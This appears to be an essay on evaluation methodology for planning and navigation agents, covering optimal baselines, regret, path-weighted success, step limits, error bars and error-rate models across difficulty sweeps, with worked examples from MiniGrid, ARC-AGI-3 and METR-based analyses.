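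### Maps the agent can't see

Suppose a maze has two ten-step corridors that look identical from the start, and the goal is equally likely to be at the end of either. Someone who knows where the goal is needs ten steps. An agent that has to explore picks a corridor, and half the time it finds the goal in ten steps. Otherwise it walks ten steps to a dead end, ten back and ten down the other corridor, for a total of 30. Its average is 20 steps, and no exploring agent can do better.

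The full-information optimum is the best reward for an agent that sees the whole map. The exploring optimum is the best average reward for an agent that has to discover the map as it goes. For the two corridors, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step, the full-information optimum is 9.0 and the exploring optimum is 8.0. A perfect explorer therefore has an average regret of 1.0 against the full-information optimum.

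The gap also grows with the size of the map. If the corridors are 30 steps long, the full-information optimum is 7.0 and the exploring optimum is 4.0, so the perfect explorer's regret rises to 3.0. In a difficulty sweep over corridor length, this agent would appear to get steadily worse, although it plays perfectly at every length. Adding corridors widens the gap further, because with $m$ corridors of length $L$, the explorer needs $mL$ steps on average, while an agent that knows the map needs $L$.

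The exploring optimum is much harder to compute because the agent's state must include everything it has learned so far. On a 5 by 5 map, each cell may be open, blocked or still unknown to the agent, which gives up to $3^{25}$ (about 847 billion) states of knowledge before counting the agent's position. The optimum also depends on how likely each possible map is. If the goal were in the left corridor 90 per cent of the time, the best explorer would go left first and average 12 steps.

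For this reason, testers often settle for the full-information optimum or a fixed estimate. In *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022) trained MiniGrid agents that see only a 7 by 7 area in front of them and can't see through walls or doors. For each of five tasks, they used the median reward of an optimal policy as the reference. These values were between 0.65 and 0.95 and matched earlier published results.

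In the hardest task, the agent has to find a key hidden under a box, so a policy that knew where to look would have an advantage. But several agents reached the reference value of 0.95 in training, so the limited view can't have lowered their reward much. This is partly because, under MiniGrid's reward formula and this task's limit of 576 steps, 6.4 extra steps lower the reward by only 0.01. A single median also ignores differences between levels, so an agent can exceed it on a level with a short solution without playing perfectly.

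### When no exact optimum is available

For tasks too large to solve exactly, a tester can still bound the optimum. The optimum is at least as good as any valid solution. For the other bound, the tester solves an easier version of the task, such as one without walls or one where robots can pass through each other. The real task can't have a better solution than the easier one. Fu and colleagues use such a bound to guide their search, assuming that each block in the way takes only one move to clear.

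If the easier version needs 180 steps, the best known route takes 200 and the agent takes 240, then the agent uses between 20 and 33 per cent more steps than the optimum. If the two bounds on the optimum move further apart as the task gets harder, the performance curve becomes a widening band.

Many researchers use the best known solution as the reference rather than a proven optimum. Fu and colleagues ran their five solvers on 13,860 warehouse problems, with a limit of ten seconds each, and compared every plan with the best one found for the same problem. Three of the solvers succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of problems on grids of 20 by 20 or larger, so the reference plans for those grids came almost entirely from the other two.

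The strongest solver, based on LaCAM, a fast planning method for many agents, finds a first plan and uses the remaining time to improve it. On 4 by 10 grids with six target blocks, its first plan cost 64 per cent more than the best known plan, and its final plan cost almost exactly the same as the best known one. On 80 by 80 grids with 800 target blocks, it found a first plan in 4.3 seconds on average. That plan cost 17 per cent more than the best known plan, and the final one still cost 13 per cent more.

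The first plans look better on the large grids than on the small ones, probably because the solvers had less time to improve the best known plans there, which made those plans worse. In another set of problems, each target block had its own possible goals, and only the LaCAM-based solver could handle them. Its final plan was always the best known plan, so it scored a perfect 1.00 at every size. On the largest problems, its first plans were only 1 per cent above the best known plans, but this only compares the solver with itself.

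### Human players as the reference

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, compares AI agents with people. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Someone who already knew the rules could find a shorter solution than any newcomer, but scoring agents against this full-information optimum would penalise them for the actions they need to take to learn how the game works.

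ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. The baseline for each level was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best player. But in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, so the baseline partly measured luck. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player's number of actions.

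The two-corridor maze shows why the second-best player is a poor reference. If ten people choose a corridor at random, the chance that at least two choose correctly is about 99 per cent. The second-best player would therefore nearly always take ten steps, the same as someone who knew the map. The median is less demanding, but it also differs from the exploring optimum, since it would be 10 or 30 steps in this maze and the best possible average is 20.

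ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current formula. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI completes it in $a$ actions, the level score is

$$\min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Thinking and other internal operations don't count as actions. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so an agent that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7 per cent. The total score is the average over all games.

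The later levels count most, but fewer people complete them. In the public data for one six-level game, at least 10 of the 12 players finished the first level and only two finished the last, which carries 29 per cent of the weight. The players who get that far are probably better than average, so the baseline may become stricter as the levels get harder.

In March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72 per cent. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects, while another version also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2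 Astra's perfect score came from the second version. On the standard harness it scored 70.3 per cent, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2 per cent.

Human play is no longer near the upper limit of agent performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in the more generous harness and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. The scoring cap hides most of this advantage, because an agent reaches the maximum level score of 1.15 by using about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline, and using half as many earns nothing more. A score of 100 per cent therefore doesn't show that an agent plays optimally. To measure how far the best models are from the optimum, a tester would need a stronger reference, such as the fewest actions that any person or model has needed.

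### How errors in the reference change the curve

Solvers with a fixed time limit tend to do worst on the hardest levels, which makes the agent look better there than it is. Suppose an agent and a solver produce these routes:

| Level | Shortest route | Solver's route | Agent's route | True excess | Measured excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 20 | 22 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 60 | 63 | 72 | 20% | 14% |
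| Hard | 200 | 240 | 280 | 40% | 17% |

The agent's true excess quadruples from easy to hard tasks, but the measured excess less than doubles because the solver also gets worse. A reader might wrongly conclude that the agent copes well with difficulty.

A reference that is too high exaggerates the decline. This happens when an exploring agent is compared with the full-information optimum, as in the two corridors. It also happens when the reference is a bound from an easier version of the task and that bound gets looser as levels get harder.

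Leaving out the levels the solver can't finish causes another error. The LaCAM-based solver failed on 20 per cent of the 80 by 80 problems with 800 target blocks. Those are likely to be among the hardest, so dropping them would make the largest setting look easier than it is.

Checking the solver against exact answers on small levels can catch programming mistakes, but it doesn't show how the solver performs on large levels. A better test is to rerun the solver on a sample of the hardest levels with, say, ten times as much time. If its solutions improve noticeably, the original reference was too weak on those levels. If they don't, the solver may still be stuck on the same poor solutions, and only an upper bound on the achievable reward can rule that out.

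## Scoring an agent against the optimum

On levels A and B, the goal earns 10, each step subtracts 0.1, and the optimal paths of 10 and 60 steps earn 9.0 and 4.0. Suppose an agent takes 40 per cent more steps than it needs on both levels, 14 on A and 84 on B, and so earns 8.6 and 1.6. Its reward falls from 96 to 40 per cent of the optimum, and its regret rises from 0.4 to 2.4. By both scores the agent does worse on the harder level, but by the ratio of steps taken to steps needed, it does equally well on both.

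The table adds a second agent, which wastes four steps on every level and so takes 64 steps on B. It assumes a step limit of 100, a random policy that never reaches the goal, and agents that never walk into walls.

| Score | Level A, 14 steps | Level B, 84 steps | Level B, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimality rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward ratio | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
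| Regret | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Regret as a share of a random policy's | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Success weighted by path length | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Per-action accuracy | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

From A to B, the second agent's reward ratio falls, its regret stays the same and its path-weighted success rises. A researcher could report a decline, no change or an improvement from the same two attempts, depending on the measure.

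### Success rate and optimality rate

The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal within the step limit. The optimality rate is the share that do so by a shortest path. Let $S_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ the number of steps the agent took and $L_i$ the optimal path length. Over $N$ attempts,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad \text{optimality rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,[p_i = L_i],$$

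where the bracket is 1 if the two lengths are equal and 0 if they aren't. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, report both for maze-solving networks, and one network's optimality rate fell clearly below its success rate, so it often reached the goal by a needlessly long route.

The success rate does not depend on the length of the route, while in the optimality rate one wasted step counts the same as a complete failure. The optimality rate also falls on longer levels even when the agent's chance of error per move stays the same. If each move has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the agent finds a shortest path on 82 per cent of 10-step levels and 30 per cent of 60-step levels.

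Testers also have to decide what counts as reaching the goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommend requiring the agent to signal that it has finished, because otherwise it gets credit for reaching the goal by chance. A grid world that ends the attempt automatically at the goal gives the agent credit even when it got there by chance.

### Reward ratio and regret

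The reward ratio on a level is $V_\pi(\ell)/V^*(\ell)$, the agent's expected reward divided by the optimal reward. It is easy to interpret, but adding a constant to every attempt's total reward changes the ratio without changing the best policy or the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the designer of A and B stops paying for the goal and keeps only the penalty per step. Every successful attempt now earns 10 less. The optimal rewards become −1.0 and −6.0, and the first agent earns −1.4 and −8.4. Its ratio is 1.4 on both levels, so the fall from 0.96 to 0.40 has vanished. If the goal paid 20 instead, the ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.83. In all three versions the regret is 0.4 on A and 2.4 on B, because the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. (A constant added to every *step* is a different matter, since it can make dawdling profitable and so change the best policy.)

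Regret still depends on the units of reward, so doubling every reward doubles it. It can also be misleading when an agent fails. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that never reaches the goal earns −10 on both levels, so its regret is 19 on A and 14 on B. The agent seems to do better on the harder level only because the optimal reward there is lower.

Dividing by a random policy's regret fixes both problems:

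$$\text{scaled regret} = \frac{V^*(\ell) - V_\pi(\ell)}{V^*(\ell) - V_{\text{random}}(\ell)}.$$

A score of 0 means optimal play and 1 means play no better than random. The helpless agent now scores 1 on both levels. Many papers reverse the scale, so that 1 is optimal and 0 is random. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for simulated robots, but its "optimal" scores are conventional values taken from earlier papers, not computed by a solver. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the optimum with the best performance that the agent's measured capabilities allow.

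The score is unreliable when the baseline is close to the optimum. If random play does nearly as well as optimal play, as it may on a tiny map, the denominator is close to zero and a trivial loss looks large. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models ask useful clarifying questions, has this problem when a request is already clear, because its baseline is the best immediate answer. It adds a small constant to keep the division stable. An agent that does worse than this baseline can score above 1.

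Dividing by the random score alone is even riskier. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a platform for testing agents on Atari games, includes Freeway, where random play scores close to 0. Learning agents scored between 10 and 20, which became thousands after the division. In Asteroids, no learning agent scored above 1 after the same division.

### Success weighted by path length

Anderson and colleagues proposed a score that combines success with the length of the route:

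$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i}{\max(p_i, L_i)}.$$

A failure scores 0, a shortest path scores 1, and a successful route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. The score is usually abbreviated as SPL, but Wang and colleagues use SPL to mean the shortest path length itself. The score is still standard in robot navigation, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric.

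Anderson and colleagues point out that an average score of 0.5 can mean that the agent solves half the levels perfectly, or that it solves all of them by routes twice as long as necessary. Reporting the success rate as well shows which is the case. The maximum in the denominator caps each level's score at 1, so if a weak reference solver returns a path that is longer than necessary, an agent that finds a shorter one gets no more credit than one that matches it.

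*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists further problems. A robot that drives 30 metres and stops just short of the target area scores 0, the same as one that never moves. Slight variations in where a robot stops can therefore give nearly identical journeys very different scores, which makes the average very noisy. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, so a robot could look all the way round before every move. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that pausing doesn't lower the score either, and that the shortest path may not be the fastest for a robot that has to slow down for tight corners. On a grid, a tester can penalise turns by counting actions instead of distance.

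The most serious problem for a difficulty sweep is that the same number of wasted steps lowers the score more on short paths. Four wasted steps bring the score down to 0.71 on a 10-step level but only to 0.94 on a 60-step one. Batra and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the score between sets of levels with very different optimal path lengths, as a sweep over map size does. I would still plot it, but next to regret, because the two scores change differently with path length depending on whether the agent wastes a fixed number of steps or a fixed share.

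### Scoring individual actions

Per-action accuracy is the share of an agent's actions that are optimal in the state where it took them:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\,[a_t \in A^*(s_t)],$$

where $T$ is the number of actions in the attempt and $A^*(s_t)$ is the set of optimal actions in state $s_t$. Arghal and colleagues calculate this for each attempt and then average over the attempts on a grid. It gives some credit to failed attempts, which the success rate doesn't.

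The numbers are less flattering than they look. On a grid with moves in four directions, every step into an open cell brings the agent exactly one step closer to the goal or takes it one step further away. A wrong step therefore costs two: the step itself and one to undo it. For a successful attempt that never bumps into a wall, this gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{L}{p}\right),$$

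so an accuracy of 75 per cent means a route twice as long as necessary. An agent that shuttles forever between two neighbouring cells scores 50 per cent.

Lucky guesses also become rarer as obstacles increase. On an open floor, if the goal lies up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random agent is right half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal, so the random agent is right a quarter of the time. This can explain part of the drop in accuracy as obstacle density rises, so it helps to plot the random agent's accuracy as well.

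Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. In *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), two networks chose the right move about equally often on 28 by 28 grids (89 and 87 per cent), but one reached the goal in 97 per cent of attempts and the other in 74 per cent.

A tester can weigh mistakes by how much expected reward they lose. The regret of a single action is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the best expected reward from the current state and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected reward still possible after taking action $a$. On levels A and B, each wrong step has a regret of 0.2. The first agent takes two wrong steps on A and 12 on B, so its total regret is 0.4 on A and 2.4 on B.

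*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses this method to find where language models go wrong, which a success rate could not show. The models play through 60 short stories in which they may read records and then travel back in time to change something, but they can no longer change anything they have read about. In one story, reading a photo first cuts the best possible chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent, so reading it has a regret of 0.7. In the stories built around such a trap, at least 97 per cent of the regret of three of the five models came from reading records.

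### Divergence from the optimal actions

Arghal and colleagues also compare the agent's whole distribution of actions with an optimal policy that splits its choices evenly among equally good moves. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the agent's action probabilities $\pi$ and the optimal ones $\pi^*$ in some state, with $m = (\pi + \pi^*)/2$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{m(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi^*(a)\log_2\frac{\pi^*(a)}{m(a)}.$$

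With logarithms to base 2, identical distributions score 0 and distributions with no action in common score 1. The average covers all the states the agent visited.

This score penalises an agent for consistently choosing one of several equally good actions. If going up and going right are both optimal, an agent that always goes up plays perfectly, but its divergence in that state is 0.31. Such ties are common on an open floor and don't exist in a maze without loops. A perfect agent with a fixed preference would therefore appear to improve as the obstacle density rises.

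Computing the divergence also requires an estimate of the agent's probability of making each move. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, but it settles on a move while reasoning, so the probability of the move it then names is close to 1. Arghal and colleagues instead count the moves the model made in each cell over all its attempts on a grid. If the model visited a cell only once, this estimate puts all the probability on one move, however undecided the model was. The divergence is less reliable on large grids if they contain more of these cells.

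### How the step limit changes the curve

A fixed step limit is stricter on larger maps. With a limit of 80 steps, the first agent succeeds on A and fails on B, although it wastes the same share of its steps on both. The limit is eight times the optimal path length on A but only 1.3 times on B, and a level whose optimal path takes 81 steps would be impossible.

The same thing can happen less visibly when the step limit depends on the wrong quantity. In the MiniGrid tasks that Andres and colleagues used, an agent crossing a chain of rooms gets 20 steps per room, whatever the size of the rooms. Seven small rooms and seven large ones both have a limit of 140 steps, but the optimal reward is 0.77 for the small rooms and 0.65 for the large ones. By MiniGrid's reward formula, these rewards correspond to optimal paths of about 36 and 54 steps, so the limit is 3.9 times the optimal path in the small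 rooms and 2.6 times in the large ones. A chain of ten small rooms has an optimal path of about 53 steps, almost the same as the seven large rooms, but its optimal reward is 0.76 because its limit is 200 steps.

Researchers have set limits in several ways:

| Limit | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand for each size | 300 steps for 3 by 3 mazes, 1,000 for 8 by 8 | Steps allowed per cell fall from 33 to 16 |
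| Equal to the map's area | 10,000 steps for a 100 by 100 maze | More than five times the longest optimal paths, of about 1,800 steps |
| Proportional to the optimal path | 1.5 times the optimal path | The same relative slack on every level |

The first row comes from *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), the second from Wang and colleagues, and the third from Arghal and colleagues. Arghal and colleagues wanted to cut off attempts where the agent was stuck moving back and forth.

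With a proportional limit of 1.5, the first agent has 15 steps on A and 90 on B, and succeeds on both. A proportional limit suits a difficulty sweep better than a fixed one, but it changes the meaning of success from reaching the goal to reaching it in at most 1.5 times the optimal number of steps. It is also strict on very short levels. If the optimal path has three steps, a single wrong step makes the route five steps long, which exceeds the limit of 4.5.

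A tester can put off choosing a limit by running every attempt under a generous one and recording when the agent reaches the goal. The tester can then calculate the success rate under any stricter limit from these records, provided the agent didn't adjust its behavior to the original limit.

### Averaging over successes only

Many papers report how much longer than optimal an agent's routes are, but only for the attempts that reached the goal. This leaves the hardest levels out of the average, and it leaves out more of them for weaker agents. Suppose two agents attempt five easy levels and five hard ones. Both take 10 per cent more steps than optimal on the easy levels. On the hard levels, the first agent takes 40 per cent more and the second never reaches the goal. The first agent's average excess is 25 per cent and the second's is 10 per cent, so the second looks more efficient even though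 it fails half the levels.

*Value Iteration Networks* contains an example of this effect. On the 28 by 28 grids, the network that succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts had an average excess of 0.078, slightly smaller than the 0.086 of the network that succeeded in 97 per cent. In a sweep over difficulty, the effect can flatten the curve or even turn it upwards, because only the easiest levels remain in the average at high difficulty.

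Comparing two agents only on levels that both solved makes the comparison fair, but it still doesn't measure performance on the hardest levels. Regret and path-weighted success avoid this problem because they include failures.

An average over all levels can still hide poor performance on the hardest ones. *No Regrets* (2024) compares training methods for a simulated navigation task by their success on the worst few per cent of levels, then on larger and larger shares. The methods performed similarly over all levels, but the paper's own method did clearly better on the hardest ones.

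### How many levels and attempts

Suppose a tester makes ten maps at one difficulty, runs an agent ten times on each and finds a success rate of 50 per cent. If the hundred runs were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. But the ten maps may happen to be unusually easy, and running the agent on them again won't reveal that.

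Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. With $n$ levels and $K$ attempts on each,

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between levels} + \frac{\text{variance between attempts}}{K}\right),$$

and the standard error is the square root of this. In Miller's worked example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions of a test, which gives 1/12 for the first variance and 1/6 for the second. Applied to the maps, this gives:

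| Design | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 maps, 10 attempts each | 100 | 10 points |
| 100 maps, 1 attempt each | 100 | 5 points |
| 10 maps, unlimited attempts | unlimited | 9 points |

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so under the first design it runs from 30 to 70 per cent. New levels usually require only computing time, so a tester should spend most of the budget on them. Some repeated attempts are still useful because they show how consistent the agent is on a single map.

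Treating related attempts as independent is a common mistake. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, warns of the same error with repeated samples, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. Attempts from different starting points in the same maze can also be related. Wang and colleagues start their agents from every reachable cell of each maze, so all the attempts in a maze share the same walls. Using every cell also biases the sample towards short routes.

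Miller advises against switching off the randomness in a language model's choices to make one attempt per map enough. Doing so changes the agent under test and can increase the variance between levels. For example, success rates of 60 and 40 per cent on two maps may become 100 and 0 per cent.

### Intervals by resampling levels

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these scores. The tester draws ten maps at random from the ten tested, putting each one back after drawing it, so some maps can appear more than once and others not at all. Every time a map is drawn, all of its attempts are included. The tester computes the average score for this draw, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the averages as the interval. Resampling single attempts instead would again treat attempts on the same map as independent and make the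 interval too narrow.

Zhang resamples whole stories in this way, with 12 attempts at each. The method fails to measure uncertainty when every level has the same result, since resampling zeros gives only zeros, and Zhang prints no interval where a model scored 0 per cent in every story. Such a score is still uncertain, because an agent that fails its only attempt on each of ten random maps could have a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent.

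To compare two agents, the tester should run both on the same levels and resample the differences between their scores on each level. The effect of level difficulty that the agents share then cancels out. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the measured difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing, together with averaging over repeated answers, can reveal differences several times smaller than those detectable without these methods. Two points on one agent's curve usually can't be paired, because a 7 by 7 map has no counterpart among the 15 by 15 maps.

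A sweep also makes false positives more likely because it involves many comparisons. If we compare two equally good agents at 30 settings, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, one or two settings will show a "significant" difference on average. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons.

### Variation between training runs

Testing one trained network on thousands of levels measures that network precisely, but a second network trained the same way may behave differently. To measure how well a training method works as levels get harder, the tester has to train several networks and resample the training runs as well as the levels. Wang and colleagues tested on 5,000 mazes but trained each design three times. They considered three runs enough because the results varied little, although one design's standard deviation was 10 percentage points on the longest routes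 in 35 by 35 mazes.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games to see how far researchers could trust results from the usual handful of runs. Median scores varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs, and one algorithm may have been better than another that had outscored it in published results. Reporting the best result during training instead of the final one also changed scores by more than the real differences between algorithms.

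Their toolkit, rliable, computes bootstrap intervals by resampling training runs separately for each task. It also offers the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of all scores. This makes sense for a collection of unrelated games, where one extreme score can dominate the mean. In a difficulty sweep, however, it could discard the hardest settings entirely, so a tester should apply it only within a single setting.

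The toolkit also includes the "optimality gap", which Agarwal and colleagues define as the amount by which an algorithm falls short of a chosen target score. Unlike regret, it doesn't measure the shortfall from the optimal reward. The target is normally 1.0, which on Atari stands for an average human player. Scores above the target count as equal to it, so an agent slightly better than the average human at every game would have an optimality gap of zero, even if it were far from the best possible play.

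## What the shape of the curve means

An agent that makes mistakes at the same rate on every level will still fail more often on longer levels, because it has more chances to go wrong. A tester needs to know what the curve would look like if only length changed before attributing its fall to anything else. That depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

### When one error is fatal

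Suppose each step goes right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the attempt. If the solution takes $L$ steps, then

$$\text{success rate} = p^L.$$

With $p = 0.999$, or one error per thousand steps on average, this gives:

| Steps in the solution | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 255 | 77% |
| 511 | 60% |
| 1,023 | 36% |
| 2,047 | 13% |
| 4,095 | 2% |

Each row roughly doubles the number of steps, as adding a disk does in the Tower of Hanoi. When plotted against the number of disks, success seems to collapse, falling from 77 to 2 per cent over four disks. When plotted against the number of steps, the same figures decay exponentially, and the agent is as reliable at step 4,000 as at step 1. Small improvements in reliability per step can also look dramatic on the longest tasks. With one error per 10,000 steps, success at 4,095 steps would be 66 per cent rather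 than 2 per cent.

An agent like this has a half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For $p = 0.999$ it is 693 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to results from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR measures the length of each task by the minutes a skilled person needs, so Ord's half-lives are in human minutes. Doubling the length squares the success rate, and an agent should reach 80 per cent success on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third, given the noise.

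The model fits best when a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses it as a null model for mathematical programming puzzles, but notes that solving these puzzles often depends on finding one correct reduction. An agent that finds the reduction may finish quickly, even if the puzzle takes a person a long time.

### When errors can be undone

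In a corridor, a wrong move costs the agent one step back, and a later move forward makes up for it. If the agent moves forward with probability $p$ and back with probability $1-p$, it advances $2p-1$ cells per step on average. To cover $L$ cells it therefore needs, on average,

$$\frac{L}{2p-1}$$

steps, assuming the corridor also extends behind the start. At $p = 0.9$ this is 1.25 times the optimum at every length. At $p = 0.6$ it is five times the optimum, and at $p = 0.5$ the agent makes no progress on average.

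With $p = 0.9$ and 60 steps to go, an agent that fails at its first error succeeds about once in 550 attempts. The agent in the corridor almost always arrives, after about 75 steps. Its regret still grows with the length of the corridor, as it does for any agent that wastes a fixed share of its steps.

A step limit can bend this curve in either direction. The table gives the success rate in the corridor under a limit of 1.5 times the optimal path length.

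| Chance of a correct move | 10-step level | 100-step level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | Over 99% |
| 0.8 | 46% | About 18% |

On long levels, chance averages out, so the agent's number of steps settles near its expected multiple of the optimum. That multiple is 1.25 for $p = 0.9$, which is well within the limit, and 1.67 for $p = 0.8$, which exceeds it. The first agent therefore appears to improve as levels get harder and the second appears to do much worse, even though their error rates don't change with length.

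### Testing data against both models

If errors are fatal and equally likely at every step, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as levels get longer, starting from 100 per cent at length zero. The tester can fit this line to results on short levels and check whether the results on long levels fall on it. Suppose an agent solves 90 per cent of 10-step levels. The expected success rate is then 81 per cent at 20 steps, 66 at 40 and 43 at 80. If the agent solves 43 per cent of the 80-step levels, there is no sign that it makes more errors per step on longer levels. If it solves only 10 per cent, its average error rate per step has risen from about 1 per cent to nearly 3, and the extra steps alone do not explain the drop in success.

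For recoverable errors, the tester should plot steps taken against optimal path length, with a step limit generous enough that nearly every attempt finishes. A straight line through zero means a constant rate of wasted steps. An upward bend means that mistakes are becoming more frequent or taking more steps to recover from. Recovery can easily take longer in larger mazes, because a wrong turn may lead into a dead end, and the dead ends can be longer. Per-action accuracy helps to separate the two explanations, but the tester should also count wrong turns, because the steps back out of a dead end are scored as correct.

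### Easy and hard levels in the same average

The straight-line test can fail when levels of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose errors are fatal, and half the levels are easy ($p = 0.99$) and half are hard ($p = 0.90$).

| | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy levels | 90% | 82% |
| Hard levels | 35% | 12% |
| Average | 63% | 47% |

Squaring the 10-step average predicts 39 per cent for 20 steps, but the agent gets 47. Its error rate per step is constant within each level. The average is higher than predicted because the hard levels have less influence on it once the agent is failing nearly all of them. This makes it look as if the agent makes fewer errors per step as it goes along.

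Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Several people, including Ord, nevertheless concluded from later fits to METR's data that error rates decline during a task. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the fits can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant error rate, can produce exactly the same curves.

Repeated attempts can help show whether the error rate changes during an attempt. In the example, the chance that two attempts at the same 10-step level both succeed is 82 per cent on easy levels and 12 per cent on hard ones, or 47 per cent on average. A single attempt at 20 steps has the same success rate because, with a constant error rate, two 10-step attempts contain as many chances to fail as one 20-step attempt, whatever the mix of levels. If an agent succeeds at both short attempts more often than at one attempt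 of twice the length, errors become more frequent as an attempt goes on. The comparison requires independent attempts and the same mix of easy and hard levels at both lengths, which is easier to arrange with a level generator than with a fixed set of tasks.

When Zhao applied a version of this method to METR's data, no model in the main analyses showed a clear decline in its error rate, and for several of the strongest models the rate seemed to rise. But this interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested the assumption on 100 chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right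 in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one.

A follow-up experiment traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps, and longer lists accounted for about half of that gap. Larger mazes could have the same effect, because a model that reads the whole map has more text to search before every move. A pass or fail at the end isn't enough to detect this, so the tester has to record whether the agent is still on course at a fixed checkpoint, in short and long levels that begin the same way.

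### A drop at a known limit

Neither error model produces a sudden drop at a particular length, so a curve with such a drop may mean the agent has a limit there.

The best-known early example comes from the Behaviour Suite, which Osband, Doron and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each task targets one ability, such as memory or exploration, and many have a size setting that raises the difficulty smoothly. The researchers measured the average regret of agents trained from scratch at each size.

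In the memory-length task, the agent sees a cue with one of two values on the first step, then only blanks and a clock. On the last step it must choose the action that matches the cue, and nothing it does before then matters. Lengths run from 1 to 100 steps, and each agent gets 10,000 attempts. The summary score is the share of runs in which the average regret is less than 75 per cent of a random agent's.

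Osband and colleagues tested three agents. DQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action, Bootstrapped DQN keeps several such estimates, and A2C learns a policy along with an estimate of how good each state is. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN had no memory and learned nothing beyond length 1. A2C, which had a recurrent network, did well up to a length of about 30 and was no better than chance beyond it.

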